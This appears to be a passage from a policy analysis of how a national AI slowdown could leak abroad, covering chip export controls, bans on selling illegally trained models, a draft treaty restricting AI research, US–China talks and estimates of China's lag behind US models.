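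Countries have already profited from gaps in chip export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies, which could not legally buy the chips themselves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its rules had forbidden this since 2023, but it took three years to say so clearly. Shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so host countries may cooperate once they expect pressure.

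### Closing the home market

A ban on selling illegally trained models needs even less agreement. The restricting country's legislature could fine businesses that bought or sold any model trained in breach of its limits, wherever it was trained. If the countries with such a ban made up 70% of the market, a relocated company would lose 70% of its potential revenue. In the carbon models described earlier, average leakage fell from 14% to 6% when the regulating countries also taxed the carbon in imports.

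Trade law might allow this. In 2001, the World Trade Organization's appeals body upheld an American ban on shrimp caught without protections for sea turtles, after the United States made the ban more flexible. The case is a precedent for restricting imports because of how they were produced. However, it concerned goods, and access to a model over the internet is probably a service, to which different exceptions apply.

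Regulators can't tell from a model's answers how much compute went into training it, so they would have to demand records of chip use and electricity, and treat missing records as a breach. A relocated company could also train an illegal model, use its outputs to train a smaller one below the limit, and sell only the smaller one, so the ban would need to cover models derived from illegal ones.

Countries that defected and kept buying would gain, since their businesses would have better models than everyone else's. This advantage would grow as the slowdown went on, and businesses at home would press harder for access. The ban would also do little to stop a state-funded project, or a Chinese company that sells mainly in China.

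### Why a country with little AI may refuse to join

A country without frontier AI companies may gain the most by refusing to join a slowdown, because the slowdown mostly works without it. It may therefore be harder to recruit than it seems, even though it gives up almost nothing by joining.

Suppose every country values a fully effective slowdown at 10 points. A country with frontier companies loses business worth 4 points by joining. If it stays out, the slowdown largely fails and is worth 3, though the country gains 2 by hosting other countries' projects. A country with little AI industry loses nothing by joining. If it stays out, the slowdown is still worth 9, and hosting is worth 4 because a few hundred engineers and a large data centre would transform its industry.

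| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Country with frontier companies | 6 | 5 |
| Country with little AI industry | 10 | 13 |
| The same country, if members won't buy models trained there | 10 | 10 |
| The same country, if outsiders get no AI chips | 10 | 7 |
| The same country, if members pay it 4 points to join | 14 | 13 |

The points are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The third row assumes that the market ban discourages every project from moving, so the country has nothing to gain by staying out and no particular reason to join. Without chips, it also loses 3 points because its own hospitals and banks need them. The threat of losing chips would work even on a government that thought AI was harmless and valued the slowdown at nothing, because it would get 0 by joining and −3 by staying out.

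Paying countries to join an agreement is friendlier than putting conditions on chip sales, but it rewards those that threaten to host halted work. Several governments with little interest in AI might make that threat just to get paid.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would give chip sales between members "a presumption of approval" and sales to non-members "a presumption of denial". The threat of losing access to chips would probably work on the Gulf states, whose AI plans depend on American chips. It would work less well on China, which the United States already denies its best chips. For China, the offer of approved sales would matter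 more, because membership would let it buy chips that it can't legally get now, as long as inspectors could monitor them.

### The precedent of the minimum corporate tax

Governments have already used a rule of this kind to stop companies from avoiding taxes. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries negotiating through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country.

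Suppose such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays €5 million there, and its home country can collect the other €10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low tax no longer saves the company anything, so the low-tax country might as well collect the €10 million itself. Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced taxes to do so.

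A market ban on illegally trained models would likewise reduce the benefit of moving, even if the destination country didn't consent to the ban. The tax deal's exemptions would be a poor template, though. The deal leaves out smaller companies, international shipping, and many pension and investment funds. It also exempts some of a company's profit in a country in proportion to its payroll and physical assets there, which makes sense for a tax meant to stop companies from moving profits on paper. In an AI slowdown, the same exemption would protect companies that moved their engineers and data centres, which the restricting country wants to keep.

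The deal also has a large exception for the United States, which never adopted the rules. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that applied them to American companies. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from the top-up taxes that other countries collect, though not from a host country's own minimum tax. A country powerful enough to retaliate can therefore win an exemption, and China might seek one in an agreement on AI.

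### What a treaty could require of researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft covers researchers in much more detail. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the superintelligence bill, and restricts research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

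Its Article VIII states that "Parties to the Agreement must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research" and lists forms of help such as "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". According to the commentary, this would apply if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop their part of the work, which would close the gap that lets researchers evade a national slowdown without moving abroad.

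Article IX suggests ways to check what researchers do. These include "Interviews of researchers who have previously worked in restricted research topics", which the United States and China would conduct and the researcher's home country could supervise. They also include "Monitoring of the employment status" of these people and of others in neighbouring fields, and "embedded auditors" in high-risk organisations.

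Neither article forbids emigration. A researcher who moved from one member country to another would find the same research banned there. If she moved to a non-member country, the treaty would rely on withholding chips and on pressure such as sanctions and visa bans.

Scher and colleagues also suggest giving researchers a reason to comply. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted AI research. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion annually, which is a lot for a research programme but not for a group of rich countries that believed the danger was extreme.

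Critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on research. The draft lets people train models using up to 10²² operations without permission, which takes 16 H100s about a week. A small group could test many ideas at this scale. Scher and colleagues reply that few people have the necessary skills, and that interviews and whistleblowers would help reveal violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. These checks would make it harder to use a discovery in a member country, but its inventor could keep it secret until she reached a country outside the treaty.

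The provisions also look illiberal, and Scher and colleagues partly agree. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so if research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider worse. They also argue that the present race could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence, and that narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

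That comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence may come soon, and it will do little to reassure an American researcher who has to answer Chinese officials' questions about her career. The interviews might also spread the know-how they are meant to contain, since an interviewer needs to understand someone's work to judge whether it is illegal. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

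### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China are far from an agreement like this. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

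In September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to discuss how to test models before release and how to keep humans in control of them.

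None of these items concerns researchers' movements, and no public account of the talks seems to mention staff or relocation. A shared slowdown is not on the agenda either. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

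The United States would therefore need to give China something in return for turning away halted American projects. Chips are the obvious offer, but the United States has been restricting China's access to them, and it announced its remote-access rule only days before the Shenzhen meeting. Selling China more chips would also make Chinese companies more attractive to researchers who wanted to leave, unless China had accepted the same limits on training.

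## How much AI progress would move, and to whom

The amount of AI progress that moves abroad depends on both how many researchers get past these barriers and how much they can add where they arrive. The best evidence on what researchers contribute after moving comes from chemists who fled Nazi Germany.

### What a few people can carry

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists emigrated to the United States. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists, and found a 31% increase in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have gone to America because their fields were already growing there, so Moser and colleagues also examined the fields in which dismissed chemists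 had worked before 1933, and found a substantial increase there too. Patenting in the émigrés' fields stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

The émigrés had this effect mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields. A headcount of migrants can therefore understate what they bring, at least in a country with plenty of people to teach. But the effect built up over years, and a slowdown may last only one year. A chemist could also resume his work in an ordinary university laboratory, while an engineer cannot train frontier models there.

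Liang Mong-song, the chip engineer whom TSMC tried to keep from working at Samsung, is the usual example of how much know-how one person can take to a competitor. He spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and was one of the main developers of its FinFET process, a way of building smaller transistors, according to AppleInsider. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* reports that TSMC believed he was the key figure behind Samsung's 14-nanometre process. He then led the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the 7-nanometre chips in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, according to Asia Times.

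That phone appeared in 2023, six years after Liang joined SMIC and about five years after TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips. He probably saved SMIC some time, but nobody knows how much. SMIC already had factories and foreign machines, and Liang was one of hundreds of semiconductor professionals who moved from Taiwan to mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post.

Yang Zhilin's case is even harder to interpret. His company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within hours it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Yang's return gave China a talented founder, but he can't have brought home the methods behind today's models, because he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Moonshot may also have learned from American models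 without anyone moving. Anthropic says Moonshot collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

Wu Yonghui took much more recent knowledge with him when he left Google for ByteDance in early 2025. But ByteDance already had a large AI team, a popular chatbot and more money for chips than almost any other Chinese company, so its later models would probably have improved a lot without him.

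Tencent's experience suggests that hiring a senior researcher cannot make up for a lack of chips. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he thinks China could catch up in three to five years, but that he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Tencent's president has since told analysts that the company will train its models more slowly and delay updates, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

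### How far behind China is

In an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following.

The first figure comes largely from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American models on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

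The second figure relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP estimates that America has a 16-fold advantage in compute, which should give the top American companies a lead of about 13 months if capabilities grow with compute as they have in the past. It also estimates, partly from experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

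These numbers fit a simple rule:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, and each doubling adds 3.25 months to the lead, for a total of 13 months. Distillation helps the Chinese companies as much as two doublings of compute would, so it halves the lead to 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes. The rule also explains why ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If American companies gave up half their compute, their lead would eventually shrink by only about three months.

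The agreement with Epoch's figure offers limited reassurance because it depends heavily on the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of five for the two countries as a whole. By the same rule, that would give a lead of 7.5 months from compute alone. Epoch observes about seven, so fast-following would account for almost none of the result. IFP's ratio is probably better here because it compares the companies that build the leading models, but nobody outside China knows how much compute the Chinese companies have.

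Estimates of the gap also vary. CAISI, a US government agency that tests AI models, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency has a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has held steady. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap for the best downloadable Chinese models had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

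*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that all of these estimates look backwards. They measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, not how long China would need to reach today's frontier. That could take much more than seven months if American companies stopped producing models to copy.

### Arrivals against copying

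Any researchers who moved to China because of an American slowdown would speed up Chinese companies, but the slowdown would also leave those companies less to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Divided by the progress forgone at home, the net change abroad gives the leakage rate:

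L = (a − f) ÷ h

The restricting country forgoes h months of progress. Its rival gains a months from arriving staff and loses f months because it has less to copy. L is the rival's net gain as a share of the progress forgone, or (a − f) ÷ h. Suppose the United States slows to half speed for a year and forgoes six months of progress. If China gains one month from arriving staff and loses two from having less to copy, the slowdown would set China back by one month overall, and L would be (1 − 2) ÷ 6, or −17%.

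A gain of one month is a generous estimate unless the researchers who arrive are unusually good. A country that makes 12 months of progress in a normal year would have to go about 8% faster to gain an extra month. With the weight of 0.4 on staff used earlier for a relocated team, and no additional chips, that would take about 22% more researchers. If China's leading companies had 1,000 frontier researchers between them, around 220 more would have to arrive at the start of the year, about four times the 54 who would return in a typical year at the rate in the Carnegie sample.

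Two months may be too low an estimate of how much progress China would lose from reduced copying. If copying always closes half the gap that compute would otherwise create, each month of progress the leader gives up sets the follower back half a month. If the leader gave up six months, China would lose three, and L would be −33%. But Chinese companies could keep learning from models already public, so the loss would not be immediate.

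American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, China will fall further behind, but it will also lose less from a slowdown because it will be copying less. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will work as well for coding, because developers need to see what a model does to their files even when its reasoning is hidden.

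People who move are only one channel through which knowledge spreads, and in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that all the channels together make up for having a tenth of the compute. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn everything they needed from others. Researchers also move in both directions, so companies with a lot of compute gain knowledge this way too.

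The American lead could shrink even if the leakage rate were negative. In the example, American developers make six months of progress during the year and Chinese developers make 11, so a seven-month lead shrinks to two. At that pace, China would catch up about 17 months after the slowdown began. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

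### When leakage becomes large

The table varies the inputs to the leakage rate. All the values are invented except the 6.5 months, which is IFP's estimate of what distillation is worth.

| Slowdown | Forgone at home | Gained from arrivals | Lost from less copying | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at half speed | 6 | 1 | 2 | −17% |
| The same, with three times the gain from arrivals | 6 | 3 | 2 | 17% |
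| The same, but the rival has already caught up | 6 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| Both changes together | 6 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Three years at half speed | 18 | 15 | 6.5 | 47% |
| Three years at half speed, rival already caught up | 18 | 15 | 0 | 83% |

A rival that has caught up loses nothing when the leader slows down, so no loss offsets what it gains from the researchers and companies that move there. It would also attract more people, because ambitious researchers could move there without giving up frontier work. China is probably some way from catching up. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder. But he was presumably not assuming that the American companies would slow down.

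In a long slowdown, the rival's loss from having less to copy stops growing, while its gain from arrivals continues. Once the leader has forgone 13 months of progress, the rival could have reached the same level with its own compute, so it has nothing more to copy and its total loss stays at about 6.5 months. Newcomers train local colleagues, as the émigré chemists did, and investors and spare chips may follow them. In the table, the assumed gains from arrivals are two months of progress in the first year, five in the second and eight in the third. If arrivals added only one month each year, the leakage rate for a three-year slowdown would still be −19%, so length alone does not make leakage large.

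### An ally, a Gulf state and China

Where researchers go affects both how much they can do and how dangerous their work is. In the table, the ally is Britain and the Gulf state is the United Arab Emirates, both assumed to be outside the slowdown.

| | Britain | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely inflow | Probably the largest among people free to choose | Small at first; depends on salaries and access to chips | Mostly Chinese citizens, including some very senior people |
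| Available compute | Can buy or rent American chips, mostly from companies the US can regulate | About 183,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase of Stargate UAE, under American licences | Perhaps two to three million H100-equivalents, shared among many companies |
| Safety practice | A state institute tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit them | Some voluntary commitments; little public record of independent testing | Extensive regulation of AI services, but many leading models are free to download |

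Britain would probably gain more useful work per researcher than any other destination, because new arrivals could join an existing frontier team. Chinese companies would also benefit if a British company pushed the frontier forward and sold access to its models, because they would have new models to copy. The slowdown would then affect them much less.

The United Arab Emirates could offer a small team more chips than the team needed, but the United States could stop supplying those chips, and most of the engineers would have to come from abroad. The country would be a serious destination only if the US government tolerated the move.

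China has the most compute outside American control, although less than it had a few months ago. Hindustan Times cites IFP's estimate that Chinese companies rented nearly a quarter of their compute remotely before the November rule. By the rule of thumb above, losing a quarter of their compute would set them back about 1.3 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to as much as nine months when defences against distillation are included. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that talent will follow the chips out of China, so the new controls could reverse the flow of researchers.

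People disagree about whether AI work in China would be less safe. Kendra Schaefer, a policy analyst, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously and is planning more regulation than its public statements suggest. She says it rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The more specific worry is about open weights, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. ChinaTalk's staff discuss in *Kimi and Xi* whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before its release. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change the government's attitude to open releases.

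If a month of progress in China were three times as dangerous as one in San Francisco, a slowdown would increase total danger once leakage to China exceeded 33%. In the table of scenarios, leakage exceeds 33% only when gains from arrivals are large and either the slowdown is long or the rival has already caught up.

### A few exceptional people, and AI that does research

People who expect large leakage can object to measuring average flows, because even if most emigrants may add little, one might know a method that makes training twice as efficient. By IFP's figures, doubling effective compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, and 220 ordinary arrivals add less than that in a year. In the one-year example, that one person would raise the leakage rate from −17% to 21%, even if nobody else moved.

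Suppose one researcher in 200 has knowledge like this. If 20 people emigrate at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is about 10%, and if 200 emigrate, it is 63%. Recruiters don't choose at random, so the real chances would be higher. The Carnegie sample also suggests that a small group of emigrants can include very influential people.

But an important method rarely stays secret for long. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. If a researcher moves abroad with a method that others would have worked out seven months later, she saves her new employer at most seven months. Her move matters more if her old company has never used the method in a public product, because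 outsiders may not know that it is possible. It also matters more if her new employer has enough chips to use what she knows.

Automated research could strengthen the reply further. If AI models do most of the research, a relocated team may not need hundreds of colleagues. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A team abroad could also download a model such as Kimi K3 and use it for research without any American company's permission.

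A team with 30% of its old laboratory's staff and 2% of its compute would produce about 6% of the laboratory's output, according to the earlier calculation. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, that share would rise to only about 15%, because the team would still lack chips for experiments. Epoch AI expects automation to favour companies with the most compute.

A slowdown that banned automated research at home could remove that advantage, because the companies with the most chips could not use them for such research, while a Chinese company with far fewer chips could. If each improved model sped up work on the next, a gain of one or two months in the first year could grow much larger in the second. A leakage rate measured over the first year would then miss most of the effect.
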